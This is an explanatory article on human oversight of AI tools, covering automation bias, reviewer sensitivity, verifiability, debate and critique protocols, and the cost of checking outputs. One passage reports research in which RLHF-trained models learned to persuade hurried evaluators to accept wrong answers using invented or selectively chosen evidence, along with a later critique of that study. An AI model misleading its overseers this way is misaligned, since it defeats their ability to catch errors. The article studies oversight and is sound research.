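# Human Oversight of AI Tools as a Skill: Checking, Training and Licensing Users

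## What overseeing an AI tool involves

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to keep an AI system's mistakes from causing harm. Examples include a radiologist rereading a scan that software has already marked and an office worker checking an email that a chatbot has drafted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

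Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to guard against risks that remain despite technical safeguards. However, the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself improve outcomes, and should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Oversight is a skill because the person has to be able to catch the system's mistakes. This raises the question of whether people can learn it and whether a test or a licence could show that they have.

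### The four acts of oversight

An overseer notices that something may be wrong, finds out whether it is, decides what to do, and intervenes. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence as a control loop, in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, then watch the effect of the intervention. Failure at any one of the four steps is enough to let an error through, and each kind of failure needs a different remedy.

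A clerk in a city housing office might approve letters that an AI tool drafts. One letter might tell a tenant that they have 30 days to appeal, when the real limit is 14.

The clerk may never notice an error, because the letter reads well, the date is in its usual place, and it is the fortieth letter of the morning. Sometimes the screen shows the letter without the rule or case file needed to spot the error, and telling the clerk to concentrate doesn't help. Even when the information is there, the clerk sometimes overlooks it because of inattention, a cluttered display or lack of training.

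If the 30 days does look odd, the clerk needs a source other than the tool to check it, such as the regulation, the tenant's file or a colleague who handles appeals. If the regulation would take half an hour to find, the doubt goes unresolved. The clerk can also make the mistake of asking the tool whether its date is correct and treating the reply as a second source.

A clerk who has found the 14-day rule still has to act on it. The clerk may suspect that the tool has a newer version of the rules and send the letter anyway. Or the clerk may send it because the office counts letters per hour and rejecting a draft takes ten minutes. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the conditions that undermine oversight, and a more expert clerk would face the same targets.

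The correction then has to take effect. The system may already have sent the letter, or the clerk may be able to approve it but not edit it. The clerk may also correct this letter while the tool keeps writing "30 days" in everyone else's, because nobody has told the people who maintain it. The same framework therefore separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or managers review many outputs together and repair the system. An organisation that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of control.

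### Origins in process control and aviation

Engineers and psychologists met these difficulties in process plants and cockpits decades before chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Much of that remaining work is watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Writers on AI still repeat this argument.

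Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought people were badly suited to monitoring. Experiments on vigilance had found that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

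A deeper difficulty is that the operator lacks the knowledge to check the computer's decisions. A plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that it is working well. The computer decides faster and uses more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot follow it step by step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the job, the operator has no good reason to prefer it when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) restates the criticism for AI, noting that developers build many systems to outdo human experts and the law then requires humans to catch the systems' mistakes.

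Bainbridge's argument is strongest where the person has no independent way to check the tool's work. The housing clerk is better placed because the clerk can still look up a deadline, even if the tool writes better letters overall. But the argument does imply that we can't expect useful oversight from people who have neither the time to check nor anything to check against. It also implies that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and skills fade without use.

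The human side of the problem is called automation bias, a term from aviation research. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied how people use automated aids in flight, used it in a 1996 book chapter for the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on their research programme, describes two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. The clerk would make this error by sending a letter the tool had not flagged as doubtful, without reading it, and so missing a wrong date. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. The clerk would make this error by refusing an application on the tool's recommendation, with the contrary papers on the desk.

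In one experiment in the report, 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 among students without it. Across all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better. An aid can improve overall performance while creating a new kind of mistake, which an organisation will miss if it counts only total errors.

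Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research together with work on complacency, meaning lax monitoring of a machine that usually works. They concluded that bias and complacency overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. On their account, the clerk who misses the date may know the rule but have been paying attention to something else. Experts and novices both showed the bias, as did teams and individuals, and neither training nor instructions could prevent it. This is a problem for anyone who proposes to train AI users, but the finding comes from older decision aids and leaves open whether training can reduce the bias without preventing it.

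### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers who study AI tools write more often about reliance than about oversight. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
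| The output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. The paper also argues that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. A programmer who distrusts a coding assistant but accepts its insecure code to save time has over-relied on it, and a questionnaire about trust would miss this.

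How often people agree with the machine does not show how carefully they check its work. A clerk who approves 95 letters out of 100 may have read every one with care or none of them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adds that people may agree with a tool without being influenced by it. A clerk who already believed in the 30-day limit would have written the same wrong letter without any tool, so accepting the draft tells us little about the machine's influence. To separate the two cases, 20 of the 22 studies included a procedure in which participants gave their own answer first, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise. However, 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, so the results may not carry over to a clerk with ten years in the job.

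### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs they reject, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. Assessing a reviewer's performance requires both rates, since someone who rejects every output has a perfect catch rate.

Psychologists combine the two through signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal against background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to the people who oversee AI. Here the wrong output is the signal, and the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

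d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The theory supposes that each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and that the reviewer rejects any output whose suspiciousness passes a personal threshold. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half the curve lies below the centre, z(0.8) is about 0.84, and z(0.2), by symmetry, is about −0.84.

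Two reviewers can catch the same share of errors but differ in skill. Reviewer A rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, which gives d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Reviewer B also rejects 80% of wrong outputs, but rejects 60% of right ones. Since z(0.6) is about 0.25, B's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. B is more suspicious than A and worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but a manager who looked only at the errors caught would rate them as equals. In a batch of 100 letters with 10 wrong ones, each catches 8, but A sends back 18 good letters and B sends back 54.

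Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. On the same pile, a clerk who approves every letter without reading it makes the right call on 90, while A does so on only 80. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related argument against relying on accuracy and agreement figures, because they don't show whether an AI tool's design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

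How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on the tool and is separate from d′. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral threshold works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, while a lean towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate. A clerk who rarely rejects anything may therefore have judged the tool correctly rather than stopped reading. Telling the two apart requires both the clerk's catch rate and false-alarm rate.

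A reviewer who catches ten errors out of ten has no finite d′, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study in which people sorted images into hazardous and safe, uses a standard correction: it replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials, and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n. Ten out of ten then counts as 0.95. With so few errors in the set, the score depends heavily on the correction. A d′ also describes a person's performance on particular material, so the same clerk could score well on misspelt names and poorly on misapplied rules.

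### Who the overseers are

Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight must be explicitly assigned to designated people whom the organisation has trained for the role. In practice the overseer is often whoever uses the tool, and many people now do. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's running survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other industries. Use appears to be lower in Europe. About 15% of people in the EU used AI for work in 2025, according to Eurostat figures reported by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026).

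Workers use AI most often for writing, research and problem-solving (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*), so much of what they have to check is prose and facts. Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, yet most report no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Effort may have moved from writing to checking, although these survey answers cannot show that. Gallup's August figures imply that about 21% of employees use AI at work less often than a few times a week, which gives them little practice at spotting its errors. Only 26% of employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for bringing AI into its work.

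## Judging whether an output can be checked at all

Before checking an AI output, an overseer has to judge whether they could find a mistake in it if there were one. An output's verifiability is how well a given person can determine whether it is correct with the time and material available. It depends on the reader as much as on the text, since a pharmacist can check a dose that the patient has to take on trust. There is therefore no single answer to whether people can supervise a tool whose answers they can't verify. Comparing the effort of checking a piece of work with the effort of doing it is a useful way to sort the cases.

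### Four kinds of task

Some answers take far less work to check than to produce. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 is slow by hand, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Similarly, a reader who has the source can check a quotation by searching for the exact words. For work like this, a person can supervise a tool that is much better at the job than they are, and Bainbridge's objection has little force.

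A legal memo takes a lot of work to check. Suppose a memo argues that a landlord may end a lease early and cites ten court decisions. A lawyer can confirm in minutes that the ten decisions exist. But the lawyer has to search the case law again to find out whether the memo left out a decision that supports the opposite conclusion, and that search is most of the work the firm hoped to save. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would harm the client.

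A patient usually cannot check an AI tool's diagnosis. The patient can see whether the tool has their age and symptoms right, but cannot judge which disease those symptoms point to, and an extra hour of reading is unlikely to change that. Telling the patient to be careful therefore does not help, and they would do better to find a doctor who could check the diagnosis.

A forecast can be checked only later, if at all. Suppose a tool predicts that a housing applicant will fall behind on the rent. If the office rejects the applicant, nobody will ever know whether the prediction was right, because the applicant never gets the chance to pay. Even a known outcome reveals little about a single forecast. If the tool gave a 70% chance of arrears and the tenant pays on time, the estimate may still have been accurate.

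Real documents mix claims that the user can check with claims that the user can't. The housing clerk's letter contains a deadline that takes a minute to look up, but it may also include a judgement about the tenant's case that only a lawyer could assess. A clerk who finds that the date is correct can easily feel that the whole letter is fine.

### Whether explanations make answers easier to check

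Chatbots often give reasons with their answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures whether those reasons make the answers easier to check. It defines error verifiability as how well a justification helps a reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

Their measure uses two judgements of each answer. In the first, a reader sees only the question and the answer and decides whether the answer is right. In the second, a reader also sees the justification. The researchers then sort the answers into four cells.

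| | First judgement correct | First judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Reader accepted it; a good justification keeps it accepted | Reader rejected it; a good justification wins acceptance |
| The answer is wrong | Reader rejected it; a good justification keeps it rejected | Reader accepted it; a good justification exposes the error |

Each cell's share is the fraction of its second judgements that are correct. The final score, v_bal, is the plain average of the four shares. The two shares for wrong answers are catch rates, and the two for right answers are one minus a false-alarm rate.

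The equal weights matter when a tool is usually right. The clerk who approved every letter unread was correct on 90 out of 100, but would score 1 in both right-answer cells and 0 in both wrong-answer cells. The clerk's v_bal would therefore be 0.5, the same as guessing.

Zhu and colleagues ran only one test with people, and it was small. They took a model's responses to 40 competition-level maths questions and recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. Accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them. With 152 judgements in each condition, the difference is about four judgements, far too few to show that justifications reduced accuracy. The justifications do seem to have added little for students who could already work out the answers themselves.

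All the later results in the study rely on three small AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to judge answers in place of people. In the settings the researchers adopted, the models' agreement with the students was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers call this high, though by common conventions it is moderate. The students judged only maths, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models match people on the three of the study's five question sets that test factual knowledge.

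These raters did not find more accurate models' justifications easier to check. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because they scored lower on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they followed a small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. Its accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose by 56 percentage points, while v_bal changed little. After the model was trained on preferences between answers, the share of initially accepted wrong answers that raters later caught fell from 72% to 60%. The researchers think smoother writing removed cues that had revealed the errors. Another possible reason is that a better model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where any reader would struggle.

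An older experiment raised a stronger worry, that training might make models better at convincing people of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards output that people, or a program imitating them, would rate highly. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The training barely improved the models' answers, but evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points, and the share they caught fell from 59% to 35%. On the programs, the share they wrongly accepted rose by 18.3 points.

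Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code had cut the reading passages very short during training. In about 86–88% of cases the model did not have enough text to work out the answer, and the program that gave the rewards never received the passage. A model trained this way has little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the reading set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not rerun the other set-ups or repeat the tests with people. The 2024 experiment is still good evidence that hurried readers accept persuasive wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary training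 produces them.

### What people add to a stronger system

Adding a person does not always improve on the AI tool's own performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

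The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. The AI was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

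The losses appeared in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). For tasks such as writing text or making images, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update the same team published in October 2026, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds almost the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, with small audits by the researchers. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory.

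All these figures are averages of accuracy, speed or quality. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop a rare error that would injure someone, and neither meta-analysis measured that. But the figures do not support the common assumption that a human reviewer improves a stronger system by default.

Oversight depends more directly on whether people help on the items that the AI gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 lay participants, on questions about general knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test items, and a majority vote of participants was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers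 could not have raised accuracy more than 8.9 percentage points above the model's.

The researchers used stated confidence to try to send each question to the person or the model, whichever was more likely to be right. The best version reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was much too small to confirm. The model's confidence poorly predicted which questions needed a person, and on the deception tasks it did no better than chance.

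They also showed some participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. Those participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. So most of the benefit came from people adopting correct answers that the model would have given anyway. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

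Experts might do better than these participants. Even among lay people there was one exception, a set of conversations in which the AI might have had a hidden agenda, where people scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%. People noticed social manipulation and the model detected technical threats, so combining their judgments could improve accuracy more on such material than on questions that both get wrong.

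### Substitutes for direct checking

People who can't check an answer directly usually check something else instead. The most familiar substitute is a list of sources, which replaces one hard question with several easier ones, such as whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. But these checks don't show whether the tool chose its sources fairly. The lawyer's memo can cite ten real decisions accurately and still be wrong because it leaves out an eleventh. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence.

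Zhu and colleagues found that outside information helped more than clearer presentation. Rewriting justifications as numbered steps or in simpler language gave no consistent benefit. On factual questions, v_bal improved reliably only when a stronger model had checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, with gains of 0.03 to 0.09. The reader then depends on the stronger model being right.

A second model's critique can point out a flaw that the reader would have missed. Asking a model to criticise its own answer is a weaker check, as *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) acknowledges, because the model has no outside truth to compare the answer with. If asked for three flaws, it may list three points of style. Comparing several answers has a similar weakness, since they can agree closely and still omit the same thing.

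Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge, with AI judges instead of people. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the judges checked less themselves when a critic was involved. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

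The study did not test whether people behave like these judges. If they do, a critique is most useful when the reader can check it, for example by running a program on the input that supposedly breaks it. A reader who can't do that has to decide which model to trust.

Debate is meant to make that decision easier by having two models argue for opposite answers while a non-expert chooses between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that most of the public knows little about. In the main debate experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started low partly because, by design, about half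 the participants began with a mistaken belief about the subject. When a single model argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Participants were still wrong after more than four debates in ten, but their confidence gave some indication of when to believe them. In a larger sample that included group experiments, people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence brought accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 showed a clear gain and several others showed none.

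One of the two statements in these debates was always true. In ordinary use, both debaters may be wrong, or neither may mention the fact that matters, and the person judging cannot tell this from the debate.

A user can check how often a tool's earlier answers were right instead of checking the current one. For forecasts, this track record may be the best evidence available at the time of the decision. If an accurate tool gave 200 past tenants a 70% chance of falling behind on rent, about 140 of them should have done so. But the office can only make this comparison if someone found out what happened in each case, and it will have no outcomes for the applicants it turned away.

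A record also gives an error rate without showing where the errors are. If a tool got 97 of the last 100 letters right, the clerk can expect about three wrong letters in the next hundred but doesn't know which ones. Even after 100 correct letters in a row, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The record also becomes less useful when the developer updates the model or the law changes, because it describes the old version of the tool on the old mix of cases.

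### Machine-checked proofs and understanding

Mathematics has a much stronger substitute. People and AI systems can write proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Someone who trusts that program can accept a proof without following it, even if the system that wrote it is far better at mathematics than they are.

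The person still has to check that the statement proved is the one they wanted, because Lean can't detect a difference between the two. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and Lean sets any number divided by zero equal to 0. A theorem that uses these operations carelessly may be true in Lean but differ from what its author meant. An author can also include assumptions that contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows. The person therefore has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and any added assumptions. This may take minutes for a simple claim about whole numbers, and much longer for a claim that depends on many new definitions.

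Knowing that a result is correct is also different from understanding it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The release included a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that month. According to Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas then studied the proof closely with several other leading experts and the help of GPT-6 Astra, and gave talks explaining it to colleagues.

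STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has built this distinction into its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI tools, which have made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. The organisers worry that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own talks.

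STOC requires evidence that a paper is correct and that its authors understand it. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, a submission must include proofs that let readers fully verify its main claims, and its human authors are responsible for everything in it. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits.

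Authors and reviewers may both use AI, and each author may submit at most five papers. The organisers describe these policies as experiments. The video is an imperfect test because an author could rehearse an AI-written explanation, and nobody asks questions during the recording.

An overseer does not always need this kind of understanding. An engineer can rely on a proved formula without knowing why it holds. But someone has to understand the result well enough to judge whether it answers the original question and whether it still applies when conditions change.

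### The conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* offers a way to compare these cases. It holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what results from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
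- **Self-control:** they can choose an action, carry it out and keep their attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

The first three conditions make up the paper's definition of moral responsibility. By this definition, an employee who signs off an output without adequate knowledge of the risk is not morally responsible for missing an error, even if the organisation's procedures name them as the reviewer.

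The conditions are deliberately vague about how much of each is enough, because that depends on the setting. They come from philosophical analysis, not an experiment. They are useful for showing what is missing in a particular case.

A reviewer can easily get epistemic access to a sum or a quotation, so if an error gets through, the reviewer probably lost concentration or didn't want to look. More information won't help much with either problem, but better working conditions might. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the four conditions by arguing that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

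Epistemic access to the legal memo takes time. Even a good lawyer may not gain it in a fifteen-minute review, and the employer who set that limit is the one who can allow more time.

Users must decide whether to act on a forecast before they can know whether it is right. The housing official can accept or refuse the applicant on the day of the decision, but by the time the outcome is known, it may be too late to change that decision. The official can still oversee the tool across many cases by recording what happened and withdrawing the tool if its forecasts are poor.

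A patient who cannot tell whether the diagnosis is correct can still have epistemic access, because the condition requires only enough knowledge to reduce the risk. That can be much less than the knowledge needed to make a diagnosis. A patient who realises that they can't judge the answer, and knows that a doctor can, is able to wait for the doctor before acting on it. People with no medical training can plausibly be taught to do this, but it only helps if they can get to a doctor in time.

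## Deciding how much to check

An overseer who could check an output still has to decide whether the check is worth its cost. On average it is when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the output contains a serious error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the loss that the check prevents, averaged over all outputs, most of which are fine. If nobody present can judge the answer, d is close to zero and checking wastes time however large L is.

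### A worked example

Suppose that 2% of the letters from the housing office's AI tool contain a serious error, that the clerk catches 60% of those, and that each one that reaches a tenant causes a loss of £500. The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply p by d. The clerk catches a serious error in 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% of letters.
2. Multiply the result by L. The check prevents an average loss of 0.012 × £500 = £6 per letter.
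3. Add up c. Reading a letter takes six minutes, which costs £1.80 at £18 an hour. The clerk also rejects 2% of the correct letters, and redoing each of those costs £10, which adds about 20p per letter. The total is £2.
4. Compare the two. The check prevents £6 of loss for £2, so it pays.

If a better tool makes serious errors in only 0.5% of letters, the same check prevents £1.50 of loss per letter on average, which is less than the £2 it costs. The check breaks even at an error rate of c/(d × L), or £2/£300, which is about one letter in 150.

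A check can save more than it costs and still let errors through. Of 200 letters from the first tool, about 4 have serious errors, and 1.6 still reach tenants after the check. A second reader who caught 60% of the remaining errors would prevent another £2.40 of loss per letter, just above the cost of the second reading. But that estimate assumes the second reader notices different things from the first, and some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

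A narrower check is often better value. If half the serious errors are wrong deadlines, and a one-minute lookup catches 95% of them, the lookup costs 30p and prevents £4.75 of loss. It would still save more than it costs with the better tool, but reading the whole letter would not.

Finding an error prevents the loss only if someone then corrects it, so d has to cover both. A clerk who spots the wrong date but can't change the letter has a d of zero. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system for US food-aid payments in which AI flags suspect cases and human reviewers correct them. When reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target if the AI flagged every error it could detect, and 17 did if it flagged 60%. The counts were the same when the AI's detection was held at 80% and the reviewers' correction rate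 was set to 100% and then 60%.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The example treats p and d as independent, but d tends to fall when p does. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the later study *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

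Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They knew the session was a study, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

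People are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A clerk who is good at catching common mistakes, such as wrong dates, could therefore still miss an unusual one.

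*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before they reported one (g = −1.80), but their sensitivity, d′, did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be less extreme. On this account, a clerk who almost never sees a wrong letter becomes readier to explain an oddity away, but can still tell wrong letters from right ones as well as before. Attention may also matter. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most of the misses in an experiment with 60 people to drifting thoughts.

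Most of this research used pictures without any AI output. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* comes closer to the clerk's job. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and a mock AI tool drew a box around what it took to be the T. Sometimes the box held an L, as anyone who looked inside could see. Participants nearly always noticed this error when the tool was right half the time, but less often when it was right 95% of the time. A follow-up experiment compared tools that were 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. Where a tool made only one kind of error, participants again noticed a smaller share of errors when the tool was more accurate, but the difference was too small to be statistically clear.

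Suppose an update halves the housing tool's serious errors to 1%, and the clerk's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. The check now prevents 0.01 × 0.3 × £500 = £1.50 of loss per letter, which is less than the £2 it costs. A more accepting clerk also rejects fewer correct letters, but even with no false alarms, the cost of the check, c, would be £1.80, which is still more than the loss it prevents.

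Of 200 letters, 2 now have serious errors and 1.4 of those reach tenants, hardly fewer than the 1.6 before the update. If the office follows the cost rule and stops checking, both will reach tenants, which is more than with the worse tool. However, the fall in the clerk's catch rate to 30% is an assumption, and it is steeper than the experiments support for so small a change in p. Checking would still be worthwhile if the clerk caught more than 40% of the errors, so the office needs to know its clerks' actual catch rate.

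Adding more readers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each reader is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority will probably miss it. An office could instead send a letter back whenever any reader objects, which would catch more errors but also reject more correct letters.

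Planted errors, which can also be used to test the reviewer, look more promising. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added 50 searches with known targets to 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which had a target. People then found more of the real targets, but the extra searches added a fifth to the work and helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones. Planting wrong dates might therefore do little to help reviewers catch misspelt names.

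### Where the error rate comes from

Published tests of a similar task can give a first estimate of p. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, but only 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The lower figure is the better estimate of p because the cost rule counts serious errors. Similarly, in ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but only 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter.

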